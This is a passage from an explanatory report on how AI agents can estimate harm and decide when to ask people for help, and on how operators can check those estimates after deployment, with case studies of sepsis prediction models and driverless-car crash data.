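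If the model scores the two cups at 0.55 and 0.40 and the cutoff is 0.2, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If a better model scores them at 0.9 and 0.08, only one stays on the list and the robot goes ahead. A better model lets the robot ask less often at the same target rate. The guarantee only covers whether the right action is on the list, so the robot can still choose a wrong action without asking. It also counts putting a cup in the wrong cupboard the same as putting metal in a microwave.

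A system with poorer information calls a person needlessly more often. If Kim and colleagues' rice-pouring robot arm had called a person instead of stopping, the camera-only version would have made about twice as many needless calls as the version with a touch sensor, for the same rate of spills.

### When an agent can stop asking

Ideally, an agent would learn from the answers and need less help over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this is possible if a single mistake can cause irreparable harm. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action carries some risk of catastrophe, but the agent is never told how large that risk is. The goal is that, as the number of steps grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's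 and the share of steps at which it asks for help falls towards zero.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that every learning method fails in some environments if the share of steps at which the agent asks its mentor for help falls towards zero. In those environments, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

For example, suppose that one number describes each situation and that its possible values fall into 10,000 bands. In each band, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Knowing the safe action in one band doesn't help the agent identify it in another. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 of the bands. It will make about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

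Their other main result shows that both the extra risk and the share of questions can approach zero if three main assumptions hold:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known set, and this set is simple enough for an agent to learn in ordinary problems without catastrophes.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the added risk is at most proportional to the difference between them.
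- The agent can measure how similar two situations are, and can ask the mentor at any step.

For some sets of policies, new situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region.

The agent gives more weight to policies that have predicted the mentor's answers well, and it usually follows those policies. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor took the same action when asked earlier in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random. Learning from the answers limits how many mistakes it makes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

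The guarantee improves slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, the limit on the extra risk after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the limit on the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, these factors are 1% and 10% if n is 1, but 52% and 72% if n is 10. The limits describe the worst case, so a real agent might do much better.

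Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to agents that must also earn rewards where some actions are irreversible. They proved that such an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. The share of steps on which it asks also falls somewhat faster than in the earlier result, to about 53% after a million steps when n is 10. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a perfect measure of how familiar a situation is, which nobody has. Giving the agent records of past decisions at the start could reduce the number of questions.

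On the grid, the assumption about similar situations could fail at the freezing point. A switch that is safe at 1°C may be dangerous at −1°C if frost makes the relays stick, so the agent would need a measure of similarity that puts these temperatures far apart. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor's performance, so if the operators don't know about the relays, an agent that copies them perfectly will cause the same outages.

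The mentor in these theorems also never gets tired. An agent that made a decision every five minutes and asked for help with 53% of them would send the operators about 150 questions a day, about 100 times as many as the 2021 competition's attention budget allowed. It would ask about every unfamiliar situation, however harmless, because it would have no estimate of the harm. A calibrated hazard estimate could prevent many of those questions, but only if it were reliable in situations unlike any the agent has seen.

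## Checking the estimates after deployment

A controller that passed every test may become less accurate in service. Relays wear out, new power stations change the flow of current, and operators change how they respond to warnings. The operators therefore have to keep comparing the estimates with what happens. This is harder than during testing because people now act on the warnings, and if they prevent the harm, they can't use it to confirm that the warning was right.

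### What to record

For each decision, the operators need a log that contains:

- the estimate, stored before the action, with the harm event, the time span and the later response it assumes
- the information the controller had, and the versions of its model and policy
- what the controller did, including any decision to hold back
- what people or other safety systems did afterwards, and when
- whether the harm event occurred within the time span

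Human responses are easy to leave out of the log because staff often act outside the system that keeps it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, since this can explain why a model seems to become less accurate.

The versions matter because the operators have to retest the system after any change of model, policy or setting. They can also run a new model for a while without showing anyone its estimates.

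A simple monitor keeps a running total of outcomes minus estimates, Σ(y − q), which stays near zero if the estimates are calibrated. If the controller estimates a 0.1% risk of an outage for each of 10,000 switches, the operators should expect about ten outages, give or take three. If the true risk is double the estimate, they should expect about twenty. The operators therefore need roughly 10,000 switches to distinguish a doubled risk from chance.

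When the estimates have drifted, developers can recalibrate them on recent data. The simplest correction multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor in every case. With twenty recent outages, developers can estimate that factor to within about 22%. Separate corrections for quiet and loaded lines would need about twenty outages on each type of line. Older data would supply more outages, but from conditions that may no longer apply. Developers should then check the correction on later cases that they did not use to fit it.

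### When a warning prevents the harm it predicts

Suppose a hospital's warning system rates 1,000 patients at a 10% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and this is exactly right if nobody responds. Staff treat 900 of them, which cuts the risk for those patients to 0.5%. The expected number of harms is

900 × 0.5% + 100 × 10% = 14.5,

or 1.45% of the 1,000 cases. Anyone who compares this with the stated 10% will conclude that the estimates are about seven times too high. The running total will be about 85 harms below zero, which is nine times the typical variation due to chance. Collecting more data would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

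If developers retrain the system on these records, it will learn to state a risk of 1.45%. Staff who treat patients only when the stated risk is above 5% will then stop treating these patients, and harm will rise from about 15 to 100 cases per 1,000.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) warned that when a model helps people prevent bad outcomes, it also changes the data that later models learn from. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, describes simulations of this effect with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. After a single retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9–39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classified. A mortality model also lost 8–15% of its specificity when it was created after a kidney injury model was already in use. A log should therefore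 include the warnings from every system that could have influenced staff.

Overestimates of harm can also lead to outcomes that seem to confirm them. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the treatment and more of them die. After retraining on these deaths, the model estimates that such patients have no chance of survival.

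### Why good calibration in use can be a bad sign

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, that if a model that gives a single risk for each patient is calibrated on the historical data and remains calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, it has made no useful difference. Either the doctors treat patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it doesn't affect the outcome.

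In the blood pressure example, the estimates stopped matching the outcomes because the warnings worked. But a mismatch doesn't prove that warnings worked, since a model that has become inaccurate also produces one.

Discrimination can mislead people in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with fast-growing tumours, because a model predicts that they will die soon. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die even sooner. The survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, and the model's AUROC goes up even though its use has shortened lives. The formal results cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated everyone or no one, but they show that neither calibration nor AUROC can establish that a system is doing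 good.

### Finding the risk without intervention

The theorem doesn't apply to conditional forecasts, which give a separate risk for each response. If the hospital's system estimated a 10% risk of harm without treatment and a 0.5% risk with it, developers could check whether about 10 of the 100 untreated patients and four or five of the 900 treated patients were harmed.

This comparison is fair only if the untreated patients are like the others. Suppose staff can see which patients look healthier, and leave untreated 100 whose risk is only 2.8%. Without treatment, the other 900 would have had a risk of 10.8%, so the 10% forecast is right for the whole group. But only about three of the 100 untreated patients come to harm, so the forecast looks more than three times too high. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns for this reason against updating a model on patients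 who received a score but no treatment.

Analysts can try to correct for the difference if the conditions discussed earlier for confounded records of past actions hold. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) provides ways to estimate the calibration curve for risk without treatment. When simulations in *Prediction under interventions* (2023) violated such conditions, the errors in measures of discrimination were only modest, but the errors in calibration were larger in some scenarios.

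Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, start instead from an estimate of how well the treatment works. For patients who triggered a warning, their method amounts to

risk without the system = observed rate + (extra share treated because of the warning × reduction in risk).

In the example this is 1.45% + 0.90 × 9.5% = 10%. If staff would have treated 300 of the 1,000 patients anyway, only 60% of patients were treated because of the warning, and the result is 7.15%. This is the correct risk without the system, but not the risk if nobody treats the patient, so developers have to compare it with an estimate of the same risk. The result also depends on the assumed benefit of treatment. If analysts assume that treatment reduces the risk by 8 percentage points instead of 9.5, they get 8.65% instead of 10%.

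Ansari and colleagues tested the method in simulations where the warning system's true accuracy never changed. When warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed share of warnings that were correct was off by about 65%, while the corrected figure stayed close to the true value. They also give a formula for calibration plots but report no results for it. The method assumes one prediction per patient and staff who respond only to alerts, so it would need further work to cover an agent that gives a new risk estimate at every step.

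They also caution against simply adding treatment as another model input. Because staff tend to treat the sickest patients, the model may learn that treatment raises the risk.

If engineers can replay an event in a simulator, they don't need to know why people intervened. Grid engineers can restart the simulation from the moment of a warning and leave out the operators' response. Developers of self-driving cars can replay the seconds before a safety driver took over. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes a related method that tests the company's driving software in conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. Hospitals can't use replay because they can't repeat a patient's case with the intervention left out.

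Developers can test the estimates most directly by withholding some warnings at random. If the hospital system still calculates the risk for these patients but doesn't show it, developers can compare the hidden estimates with what happens under ordinary care. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) likens setting aside such a group to running a clinical trial and notes that patients in the group lose the benefit of the warnings.

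Withholding warnings can harm many patients. Suppose staff intervene only when they see a warning. Measuring a 10% risk to within a tenth of its value would take about 900 withheld warnings, and about 77 more patients would be harmed than if staff had seen those warnings. For a risk of 0.1%, the same precision would take about 100,000 withheld warnings. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding becomes harder to justify once a system is part of standard care. Withholding is reasonable for mild and reversible harms, or where nobody knows whether responding helps. For a city-wide outage, replay and causal adjustment are the only acceptable options, and developers should be suspicious if the two disagree.

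Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a different kind of trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and the others don't. This shows whether using the model improves patients' health, which matters more to a hospital than calibration. It also provides calibration data if the model runs with its output hidden from the caregivers without access. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

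### The Epic sepsis models

A well-known case of checking a deployed medical model concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Staff use the score as advice and decide for themselves whether to test or treat.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before outside researchers had examined it thoroughly. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that a later validation at a large academic hospital found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in other validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

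Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each one, they found the cutoff score that catches 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
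|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff score (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version discriminated better than the first everywhere, but staff can't take its scores at face value as probabilities. At MetroHealth, every flagged patient had a score of at least 35, yet only 20% had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many more cases than it expected, even though all four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients. Wong and colleagues published calibration plots for each health system in a supplement.

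How often sepsis followed an alert also depended on the time span. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any time during the stay.

Alerts may have distorted these results in either direction. An alert that led staff to prevent sepsis would have looked false. But the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could have looked correct only because it prompted these orders. Wong and colleagues were mainly concerned about the second effect. They found it reassuring that the rate of sepsis didn't change when the new model arrived, but the old model had already been sending alerts, so the earlier rate could have been distorted too. They couldn't test both models with the alerts turned off because the hospitals relied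 on the alerts.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the first version's poor results might be partly due to successful treatment. The later study gives some evidence against this. After the switch, the first version ran in the background, so staff no longer responded to its scores, and its AUROC was still only 0.65 to 0.84. Treatment could still have affected this result, because staff were responding to the second version's alerts for the same patients, but the first version was probably just a weaker model.

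In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Medical AI in general is rarely rechecked once it is in use. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for monitoring after deployment.

### Predicted and recorded crashes

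Driverless cars act on their own predictions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million of those miles. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they had not released their mileage.

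These figures are good evidence that the cars crash less often than people, but they don't show whether the software estimates crash risk accurately. No company appears to have published its cars' estimates of collision risk alongside the outcomes. Even with such data, calibration would be hard to judge. The institute counted 64 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, which is enough to measure the overall rate to within about 12% but leaves only a few crashes for each level of predicted risk. The cars also brake or swerve when they predict a collision, which can prevent the crash that would have shown the prediction was right.

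Researchers have compared predicted risk with recorded crashes mainly for human traffic. They often start from time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Near misses with short times are common enough to measure. A statistical method called extreme value theory fits a curve to the shortest times and extends it to zero, where a crash occurs. If u is the cutoff for a near miss in seconds, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is

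(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the times below the cutoff and ξ the shape of the curve. The answer is very sensitive to ξ. With a cutoff of 1.5 seconds and σ at 0.4, it is about 1 in 1,000 if ξ is −0.2 and about 9 in 1,000 if ξ is −0.1.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested this approach on five intersections in Leeds. The researchers simulated five hours of traffic at each and compared the predictions with police reports from 2021 to 2023. Near misses from a simulator that had learned from real driving gave crash rates in line with the reports. Near misses from a simulator with fixed driving rules gave no meaningful predictions. The test was not very demanding, because three years of reports leave a lot of uncertainty about the true crash rates. An intersection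 with six crashes in that time, for example, could have a true rate from 0.7 to 4.4 a year.

Counting crashes in the learned simulator gave poor predictions, probably because its training data contained so few real crashes. Relying on replay carries the same risk, since a simulator can produce realistic near misses and still be wrong about which of them would end in a crash.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with about ten years of police-reported crashes on roads in California and Virginia. In both states, roads with more hard braking had more crashes, after allowing for differences such as road type. But the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, so developers using Virginia's figure to predict crashes in California would greatly exaggerate the effect of hard braking. The braking data came from September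 2025, after most of the crashes, so the study did not test forecasts. The result fits the view in *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking dangers but not for estimating their size.

Some studies test predictions for individual vehicles, but not against crashes on real roads. *MotoSafety* (2026) reports collision probabilities that closely match observed frequencies, using data from a motorcycle simulator. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that predict when a driving program's planned path will lead to a collision. Collisions made up 7–8% of cases in its data from recorded drives, far more than in real driving. The paper says that measuring realistic false alarm rates would require much longer driving records, and it leaves calibration for later work.

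There also appear to be no public records comparing hazard estimates with outcomes for AI controllers on real power grids or for software agents in everyday use. Software agents may be the easiest place to start, because they act often and many of their mistakes are minor. For example, a company could log an agent's estimate before each file deletion and check a week later whether anyone had to restore the file.
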